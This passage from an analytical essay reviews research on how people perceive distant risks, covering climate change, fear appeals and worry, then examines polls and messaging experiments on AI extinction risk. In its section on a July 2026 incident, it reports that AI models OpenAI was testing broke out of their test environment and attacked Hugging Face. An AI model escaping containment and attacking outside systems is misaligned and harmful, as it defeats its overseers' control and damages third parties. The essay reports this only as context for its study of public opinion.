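| Other people instead of oneself | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | – | 0.03 |

With a *d* of 0.92, a randomly chosen person from the "distant" group would think more abstractly than one from the "near" group about 74% of the time. With a *d* of 0.08, the figure would be 52%, close to chance. The negative result for other people disappeared once the researchers controlled for how pleasant the answers sounded, which tended to vary with how abstract they were. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of earlier experiments that found an average effect close to zero after correcting for publication bias.

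Defenders of the theory have replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, that some translations changed the meaning of the questions, and that some versions made distance confusing or barely noticeable. Their reanalysis of part of the data and their own new study both found an effect of distance in time. In the replication, time was also the only kind of distance that showed a small effect in the expected direction. Distance in time may therefore have a real effect, but the very large effect reported in the original study now looks unlikely.

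The replication tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. It did not measure worry or action, so even a complete failure of construal level theory would not show that people worry equally about near and distant dangers.

In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed climate research and found that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. This conclusion draws on 27 opinion polls with data going back to 1997, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). People who saw climate change as more distant did not necessarily do less about it. Grist reports that the review also covered 30 studies that tried to make the threat feel closer, and that more than 80% of them found no evidence that this worked.

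These findings make distance a poor general explanation of inaction, since most people don't see climate change as remote, though it could still affect the minority who do. Van Valkengoed told Grist that mistakenly believing others see the problem as distant may be one reason people underestimate how much others care, which could discourage organizers and politicians.

### Extreme weather and public opinion

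In 2006 Weber expected public concern to rise eventually, perhaps too late, as more people experienced damage from warming. Researchers have since looked for this effect after floods, fires, storms and heatwaves. Many found that people who had been through extreme weather were more concerned about climate change or more supportive of policies against it, but many others found no effect or a complicated one. An earlier review quoted in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* concluded that the relationship "still remains unclear" despite extensive research.

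One possible reason is that a person whose house floods may not connect the flood with climate change. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, studied this using a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. They estimated the average share of each country's population exposed each year to seven kinds of extreme weather over recent decades. They also asked people how much they thought climate change had increased the impact of such events in their country, and whether they supported five climate policies.

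For five of the seven kinds of weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of the policies. Support was higher where more people had been exposed to wildfires and lower where more had been exposed to heavy rain, but neither result held when the researchers also controlled for a country's size and its general belief in climate change. People who attributed extreme weather to climate change, however, were more supportive for all seven kinds of weather.

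A flood kills particular people, but it is a concrete harm *of climate change* only if someone can identify climate change as a cause. Tracing the cause is harder than it was in the 1993 *E. coli* outbreak, because climate scientists can usually say only that warming made a flood more likely or more severe.

The study can't show that linking extreme weather to climate change changes anyone's mind. Cologna and colleagues point out that people who already support climate policies may be quicker to blame climate change for a storm. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers did not know which participants had been through a disaster, and a comparison of about 65 countries could easily miss a modest effect. Attribution strengthened the link between exposure and policy support for heatwaves and tropical cyclones, but for droughts, river floods and wildfires that link was stronger among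 people less inclined to blame climate change. Perhaps those who blamed it already supported the policies so strongly that exposure could add little.

Support also depended heavily on how much a policy would cost the respondent. Worldwide, 82% very much supported protecting forests and other land, but only 29% very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels and 22% higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods. Experiencing a disaster would have to do more than raise people's concern to close that gap.

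### The lake that stopped freezing

People may also miss a harm because it arrives gradually. Princeton, New Jersey, has had few dramatic climate disasters, but it has lost a tradition. Its lake used to freeze regularly and residents skated on it, until it failed to freeze for several years in a row. A student's research into this loss led to the experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

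Participants saw the climate history of a fictional town, either as a chart of its winter temperatures or as a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two charts. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more (*d* = 0.40), which means a random person from that group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen the temperatures. The results were similar with real lake data.

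*Informing the Boiling Frog* suggests why. In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to see a sudden shift and agreed more about when it had happened. The paper calls this shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. Everything in the chart is true, but some people form a false belief about how the change occurred. The chart may still correct a larger error if they would otherwise have noticed no change at all.

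The experiments don't show that the lake chart had its effect because a frozen lake is familiar and easy to picture. The chart differed from the temperature chart in both its subject and its yes-or-no format, and the experiment on sudden shifts suggests that the format was at least partly responsible. The researchers leave to future work whether noticing more change leads anyone to do more about it.

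### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The best evidence on that question comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which measured several outcomes at once. The study randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to do one of eleven short exercises or to read a passage from a literary text. Behavioral scientists had proposed the exercises and expected them to work. One made climate change feel closer, another gave a gloomy account of its consequences to provoke negative emotions, and a third asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

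Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Largest gain over the literary text |
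|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, 0 to 100 | Making it feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies, 0 to 100 | Writing to a future generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed to plant trees, 0 to 8 | None | None |

The exercise that made the threat feel closer strengthened belief more than any other, but people who did it planted fewer trees. People given the gloomy message or the letter exercise also planted fewer trees. These exercises would have looked successful if only belief or sharing had been measured.

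Some exercises probably reduced tree planting partly because they used up people's patience. These were also the longest exercises, and participants who had already spent several minutes on a survey had less time for a dull task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the eleven exercises seemed to increase planting, though some others still reduced it. Learning how serious the problem is may also make planting a few trees seem pointless. The study can't separate these explanations.

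The exercises also had limited room to improve results, since people who had not done one already rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100, and about half of all participants completed all eight pages. Doubters' belief had more room to rise, and making climate change feel closer strengthened it. But the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief.

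Researchers sometimes worry that one easy action replaces harder ones. Weber called this "single action bias" and gave the example of farmers who changed their growing methods, protected their crop prices through the futures market or lobbied the government, but rarely did more than one of these. In a separate study Weber cites, farmers who could store grain were less likely to have crop insurance, which can be sensible because stored grain may reduce the need for it. In the 63-country test, people who were willing to share the climate fact planted more trees, whichever exercise they had done. This suggests that sharing did not replace planting, although the most committed people may have been more willing to do both.

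The tree-planting task measures effort, but it isn't political. A person could reasonably refuse to sort numbers and still vote for a climate candidate. Later American experiments used other actions that require effort or money. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 people. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

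### Fear and the remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing something bad that could happen to them. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with a total of 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals had a positive average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior (*d* = 0.29). They identified no circumstances in which the appeals backfired, although critics often warn that such messages make people look away. The appeals worked better when they also told people that they could protect themselves and that the recommended action would help. They also worked better when people had to act only once, as with a vaccination, than when they had to keep changing their behavior.

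The fall in tree planting after a gloomy climate message seems to conflict with this, but typical fear appeals recommend something a person can do alone, such as quitting smoking, that brings that person most of the benefit. No one can stop climate change alone, and planting one tree makes no noticeable difference. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey similarly thought governments could do more about extinction than ordinary citizens could. A message about such a threat has to convince people that acting together can work, which is harder to believe than that a vaccine works.

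In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging collective action among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the climate provisions of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. The researchers also told participants that taking part could make them happier and help them build friendships, and asked them to write about such experiences. This intervention increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Another message, which described America's landscapes as pure and sacred, had positive effects even among Republicans.

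These outcomes are much closer to mobilization than tree planting is. Participants could write to their representative in Congress, and the researchers delivered these letters. But other measures were only commitments, such as promising to attend a demonstration, and some who promised will have stayed home. The 10-point effect was also the largest, not the usual one.

Goldwert and colleagues tested belief in collective success and the emotional benefits together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the result suggests that campaigners may gain more by showing that action works than by making an already familiar threat more vivid. The remedy also has to seem worthwhile. Personal carbon footprint calculators, which BP helped popularize, give people something specific to reduce, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that feedback about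 their footprints did not change behavior.

### Reminders of death

Warnings about extinction might also make people more nationalistic, when dealing with the threat requires international cooperation. According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death protect themselves from anxiety by clinging to their group and its values. Hundreds of experiments seemed to support the theory, and a 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at a *d* of 0.82, which is unusually large for psychology.

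Attempts to repeat the effect under stricter conditions have mostly failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, published their hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting data. In the first of two experiments, 101 Norwegian students wrote briefly about either death or toothache and then rated patriotic and unpatriotic essays. Those who wrote about death did not prefer the patriotic essay more strongly. The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 784 American participants, more than 17 times the usual number for this research. Thinking about death also did not make people more generous in either experiment.

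Sætrevik and Sjåstad list other failed replications and signs that journals had published mainly the positive results. Supporters of the theory can object that the effect is supposed to appear only after a delay. The first experiment had no task designed to provide one, although participants spent about five minutes on a word task in between. Writing about one's own death for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for years of news about a threat to humanity. The replications leave little reason to expect that extinction warnings will make people nationalistic, but they don't test those warnings directly.

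### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

If people can worry about only so many things, a campaign that raises concern about one danger will lower concern about another. Weber called this limit the "finite pool of worry". In an experiment she describes, Argentine farmers rated their worries from 0 to 10 while planning a season's crops, then planned again after receiving a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Weber also suggests that fear of terrorism after September 11, 2001, reduced Americans' concern about the environment.

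The farmers' answers may reflect how people use a rating scale. Someone who rates four worries side by side, and has just learned that one is more serious, may rate politics lower to show that it now matters less by comparison, even if they are just as worried about it as before.

COVID-19 provided a much larger test because it gave nearly everyone a serious new worry. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had declined. The respondents also considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Sisco and colleagues (2023), a team that included Weber, examined worry and attention separately. People who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about the climate, the opposite of what we would expect if people had a fixed pool of worry. But public discussion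 of climate change fell as discussion of COVID-19 rose.

The limit therefore seems to apply more to attention than to worry. This matches the difference between concern and salience, since a new threat can push an older one out of the news and off the political agenda while people remain as worried about the older one as before. Researchers have run separate experiments to test whether warnings of extinction from AI crowd out concern about its present harms.

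## Polls on AI risk before and after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. But many had worried about extinction from AI for years before the breach, and leaders of AI companies issued warnings shortly before most of the later polls. The timing therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that a small real incident made a large hypothetical danger believable.

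### Concern about extinction from 2023 to 2025

Our World in Data notes that comparable polling figures on AI over many years are rare. The British polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked a very large sample in April 2023 and repeated the question that November (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more results.

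| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

The June 2025 survey has a margin of error of about 4 points. A comparison of two surveys of that size has a larger margin, because both results may be off:

*√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points*

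The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is therefore barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is clearer. Americans became less concerned about extinction while AI systems were improving quickly, and concern had begun to recover a year before the breach.

The April 2023 figure may have been high partly because, shortly before the survey, many well-known researchers and executives had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Any concern the letter raised did not last.

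People can be concerned about extinction from AI and still think other causes are more likely. In August 2025, Americans polled for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chose up to three causes they thought most likely to make humans extinct. Nuclear war came first with 55%, then climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. AI got 16%, one point more than volcanoes and tsunamis. The three-choice limit doesn't explain AI's low ranking, because many people could have added AI and didn't. Those who gave an answer picked only about 2.3 causes on average.

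The word "concerned" also makes YouGov's main question hard to interpret. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the word mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Two people who both put the chance at 1% may give different answers, one "very concerned" because everyone would die and the other "not very concerned" because it probably won't happen.

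### Low salience before the breach

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Respondents expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about, including relationships, their children's job prospects and inequality, but they ranked AI itself low among national problems. The foundation wants the public to take action on AI and had reason to emphasize people's interest, yet even it described concern as only "on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., November 2025), co-written by two people who work at the foundation, concluded that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilization.

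A poll taken weeks before the breach shows how little a belief in extinction can affect political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought it likely and did name AI.

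- Among voters who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% named AI
- Among all other voters: 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% named AI

Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue.

Voters with only two choices may save them for problems that a candidate can affect before the next election, so the numbers don't show that these voters "don't care." Participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey thought ordinary citizens could do little about extinction, and a voter who agrees has little reason to choose a candidate based on that risk.

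AI ranks higher when the question is about the future, a pattern Yeager and colleagues also found for global warming. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between that result and the 6% in the American poll, which covered only registered voters and let them choose only two issues.

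### The breach and the September warnings

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Hugging Face revealed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

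The breach did limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, the research institute METR found in August that roughly 700 AI agents, rather than the one or two initially suspected, had attacked the company over six days.

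Booth writes that many people called the breach a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI incident taken as evidence that a much worse one of the same kind is possible. Similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm. By Slovic's account, such an incident should alarm people more than its damage would justify, because AI is new and poorly understood. The breach also met most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event, since it was sudden, showed that worse harm was possible, and had a definite victim. But there was no injured person to interview and nothing like the oil-covered birds that drew attention to the Exxon Valdez.

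In September, prominent people in the AI industry issued their own warnings, and some company leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. On September 16, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, and linked the result to the industry's warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) similarly took a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans believed the leaders. But a single poll taken after a warning can't show that the warning changed anyone's mind, since respondents may have held the same view in August.

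Americans do not generally trust the people who gave these warnings. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The warnings could still have affected public opinion, because people may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, as a call to slow down one's own industry does.

### Polls in September and October 2026

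Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. YouGov's June 2025 survey put concern at 43%, but the gap doesn't show that concern rose by 30 points, because the two questions were worded very differently. The table lists four ways pollsters have measured fear of extinction from AI.

| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
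| Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | June 2025 | 43% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |

Someone who thinks AI might threaten humanity, but that people would probably overcome the threat, could agree with the first statement and reject the other three. So the 73% shows that fear of AI was widespread in September 2026, but it is little evidence of how much that fear had grown.

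Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Even after a breach in which AI agents had acted on their own, 52% chose human misuse, which at least has a familiar kind of culprit, and 33% chose autonomous agents. Still, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on September 18, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

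Despite these fears, only a minority wanted to stop AI. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Most people in the CBS poll also preferred slowing down to stopping. In October, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

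Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the Fortune article, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines kill people, but said he had no way to control what happened with AI. His answer shows that a person can fear both a catastrophe and a more immediate harm without planning to act on either.

### Opinion was already changing before July

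The best available poll comparisons mostly suggest that Americans had turned against AI before the breach. To show that the breach changed opinion, a pollster would ideally have asked the same question just before it, just after it and again after the September warnings.

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share who expected more harm had risen 11 points in a year.

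| Quinnipiac poll | More harm than good |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

The whole increase came before the breach. This is evidence against the idea that people generally turned against AI in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about their views on extinction, because an attack on a software company need not change what people expect from AI in their own daily lives.

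Other polls found rising worry before July. In June 2026, 73% of Americans said they were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). Fear of losing work may explain some of the increase. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%.

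The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed mostly the same people twice, which makes its results a useful check. The first survey ran in February and March 2026. The second ran from June 16 to July 19, ending two days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the breach. The table gives the main changes reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

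| View | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centers in their own area | 49% | 61% |

Only the last change was too large to attribute to chance. Opposition to nearby data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, while general views of AI barely changed. It rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Opposition rose by about the same amount among people who took both surveys, so the increase did not come from interviewing a different group.

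A proposed data center has a definite location, a company to blame and an obvious remedy, which is to refuse permission to build it. It is not a concrete harm as defined here, since it may not have hurt anyone yet, but it gives people much more to act on than a general statement about AI's effects over the next decade.

The data center result also shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. If Annenberg had carried out its second survey in September, someone could easily have attributed the 12-point change to the breach. Any change between a spring poll and an autumn poll may have causes other than the breach that nobody measured.

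Rutgers University surveyed Americans in August, after the breach but before the September warnings. According to its *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), half said they were worried about AI, and the share who said they were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. That increase could have come at any point in between, so the survey can't isolate the breach's effect.

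### Liberals changed more than conservatives

The national averages also don't show the growing gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged at 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

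Results for political subgroups are less precise because the subgroups are smaller than the full sample. But even with only 300 liberals in each survey, the margin of error for the change would have been about 8 points before adjusting for weighting, far less than the 19-point increase among liberals. The 1-point change among conservatives could easily be due to chance. If a quarter of adults are liberal, the increase among them would by itself have raised the national figure by almost 5 points.

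News of the breach was available to both liberals and conservatives. If it had been persuasive on its own, we would expect worry to have increased at least somewhat among conservatives. They may have heard less about the breach, or President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development may have offset its effect. Liberals may have become more worried partly because they distrust a president who resists regulation.

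The timing of the political divide fits this last explanation better than it fits the breach. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, Rutgers found that Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. By early 2026, before OpenAI announced its part in the attack, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap was about the same in the summer survey, at 80% and 58%.

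Polls after the breach found similar partisan divisions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted for the Economist from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The October poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. These results don't show whether the breach widened the divide, because neither pollster had asked the same question just before the breach.

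### British opinion as a check

American party politics probably does not explain all the growth in concern, because worry also grew in Britain, where people heard about the same breach and warnings but have a different government. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September after a week of warnings about the technology, reports the increase. Ipsos (2026) found that anxiety about technology had reached a record level in Britain.

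This makes a purely American explanation less likely, but it does not show that the breach was the cause. Anxiety about technology can include worries about phones, social media and jobs. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people worried especially about privacy and trust, and that half used AI every week anyway. The British evidence on extinction is also hard to compare with the American series, because on September 10 YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, not whether they were concerned about it.

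### Awareness of the breach

That autumn's Gallup and election-day polls show that the breach did not make AI one of the country's top problems, whatever its effect on concern. AI had entered politics through the local dispute over data centers, which played a prominent part in several major races but was already growing before July.

The breach had a limited direct effect, perhaps because many people did not know about it. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), most focus-group participants had not heard of it before the researchers described it. A few focus groups can't measure national awareness, but low awareness would limit how much the news could have changed national opinion. If a quarter of Americans had heard of the breach, one in five of them would have had to change from unconcerned to concerned for it to raise national concern by 5 points. That is possible, but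 it would be a very large effect for a single news story.

The breach could also have influenced people who never heard of it. Quinnipiac says the warnings that preceded its September poll were about rogue AI agents, and a real attack by such agents gave anyone making that argument a strong example. If the breach encouraged industry leaders to speak out, their warnings may have spread its influence to a much larger audience. Polls taken after both the breach and the warnings can't separate their effects. In the focus groups, however, people were told about the breach directly, and many were horrified.

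## Experiments that compare messages about AI risk

Unlike the autumn polls, an experiment can separate the effect of one message from that of another. Researchers have tested messages about AI this way since before ChatGPT, but they have measured different things: what people believed after reading a message, which policies they supported, or which message they found most compelling. A message can do well on one measure and badly on another. Several of the researchers also campaign on AI or advise campaigns, which matters most when they chose the messages and judged the results themselves.

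### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and pornographic deepfakes, and that this suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

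One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes and present harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

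The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance if the headlines had no effect, so the last column shows which results remained significant after an adjustment for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after adjustment |
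|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
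| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms supports the distraction hypothesis. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was precise enough to show that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The effect on beliefs about catastrophe is not fully robust either. When the third experiment measured capability on a ten-point scale, the increase was no longer significant after the adjustment.

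Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. This is unsurprising, because biased software already exists, while the catastrophe would have to happen within ten years. Participants rated how likely and how serious the outcomes were, not how much they worried about them, although the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people were "much more worried" about present risks.

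Surprisingly, people thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as the present harms. This resembles the scope insensitivity in donation experiments, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction far above something already serious.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. They can't test whether discussion of extinction crowds other harms out of newspapers and legislative hearings, where space and time are limited. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people stayed worried about the climate but discussed it less, and they could likewise stay worried about AI's present harms but discuss them less. Hoes and Gilardi also gave some participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article's main results cover only the ratings.

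### Ranking messages against each other

Even if extinction warnings don't reduce concern about other harms, they might still be a poor way to mobilize people. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

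They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person chose the most compelling and the least compelling. Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once. A simple score for each message is

*score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown*

| Invented example | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
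|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |

Forcing people to choose stops them from calling every message excellent. But the scores in the example add up to zero, as they always do when every message appears equally often. So the ranking would look the same whether all four messages would persuade everyone to call a legislator or no one.

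The scores don't measure persuasion either. Suppose the message about jobs seems compelling because nearly everyone already worries about jobs, so it changes no minds. Suppose also that the extinction message puts most people off but convinces 5% who had never considered the danger. The extinction message would rank last and still change more opinions. People may also misjudge what would make them act.

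In the real test, messages about jobs ranked first, messages about children second, and messages about existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Concreteness does not fully explain the ranking. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people were more likely to reject messages about inequality and mental health, which are closer to everyday life. Many people worried about losing work to AI even though American unemployment was low, so the jobs theme was largely about a personal threat rather than a concrete harm as defined here.

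With only three messages on each theme, one message can change a theme's position. A message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero. Other messages about extinction might also have done better or worse than the three tested.

The jobs theme may also mobilize people less than its popularity suggests. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own work. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

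Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, but their result supports their advice to campaign on everyday harms. They explain the result partly by terror management theory, whose best-known effect has mostly failed to replicate. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to warnings about AI.

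Experiments with political videos give better evidence that messages about jobs can change opinions, though not necessarily opinions about risk. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. One script claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised anyone who lost a job to AI a new one, free health care and protection from losing their home. Viewers may have become more worried about AI, or may simply have liked these promises.

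*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document and argues that the 75% figure has no credible basis. An honest estimate of job losses might persuade fewer people, so this objection also affects what the experiments can show.

A survey in the same report suggests that naming a cause can increase concern. In March 2026, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned when the same question gave no cause. The first figure should not be higher, because losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job.

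### What people believe after reading about the risks

A single sentence about AI's benefits or risks seems to have little effect on support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a sentence about AI's benefits and others a warning that it could "spell the end of humanity." Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read about the benefits, 55% among those who read the warning and 58% among those who read neither.

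Longer texts can change opinions more. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The article on risks lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. But the article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on those ratings.

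That article described errors, surveillance and students who might never learn to write well, so the experiment provides little evidence about warnings of extinction. The article also covered so many harms that nobody can tell which one persuaded people. Another weakness is that the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it may have kept careless participants like those removed from the other groups.

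Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, did concern catastrophe. A master's student wrote three articles explaining that powerful AI could cause a disaster through misuse or by escaping human control. One focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third began with fear and ended with hope. A control group read none of them.

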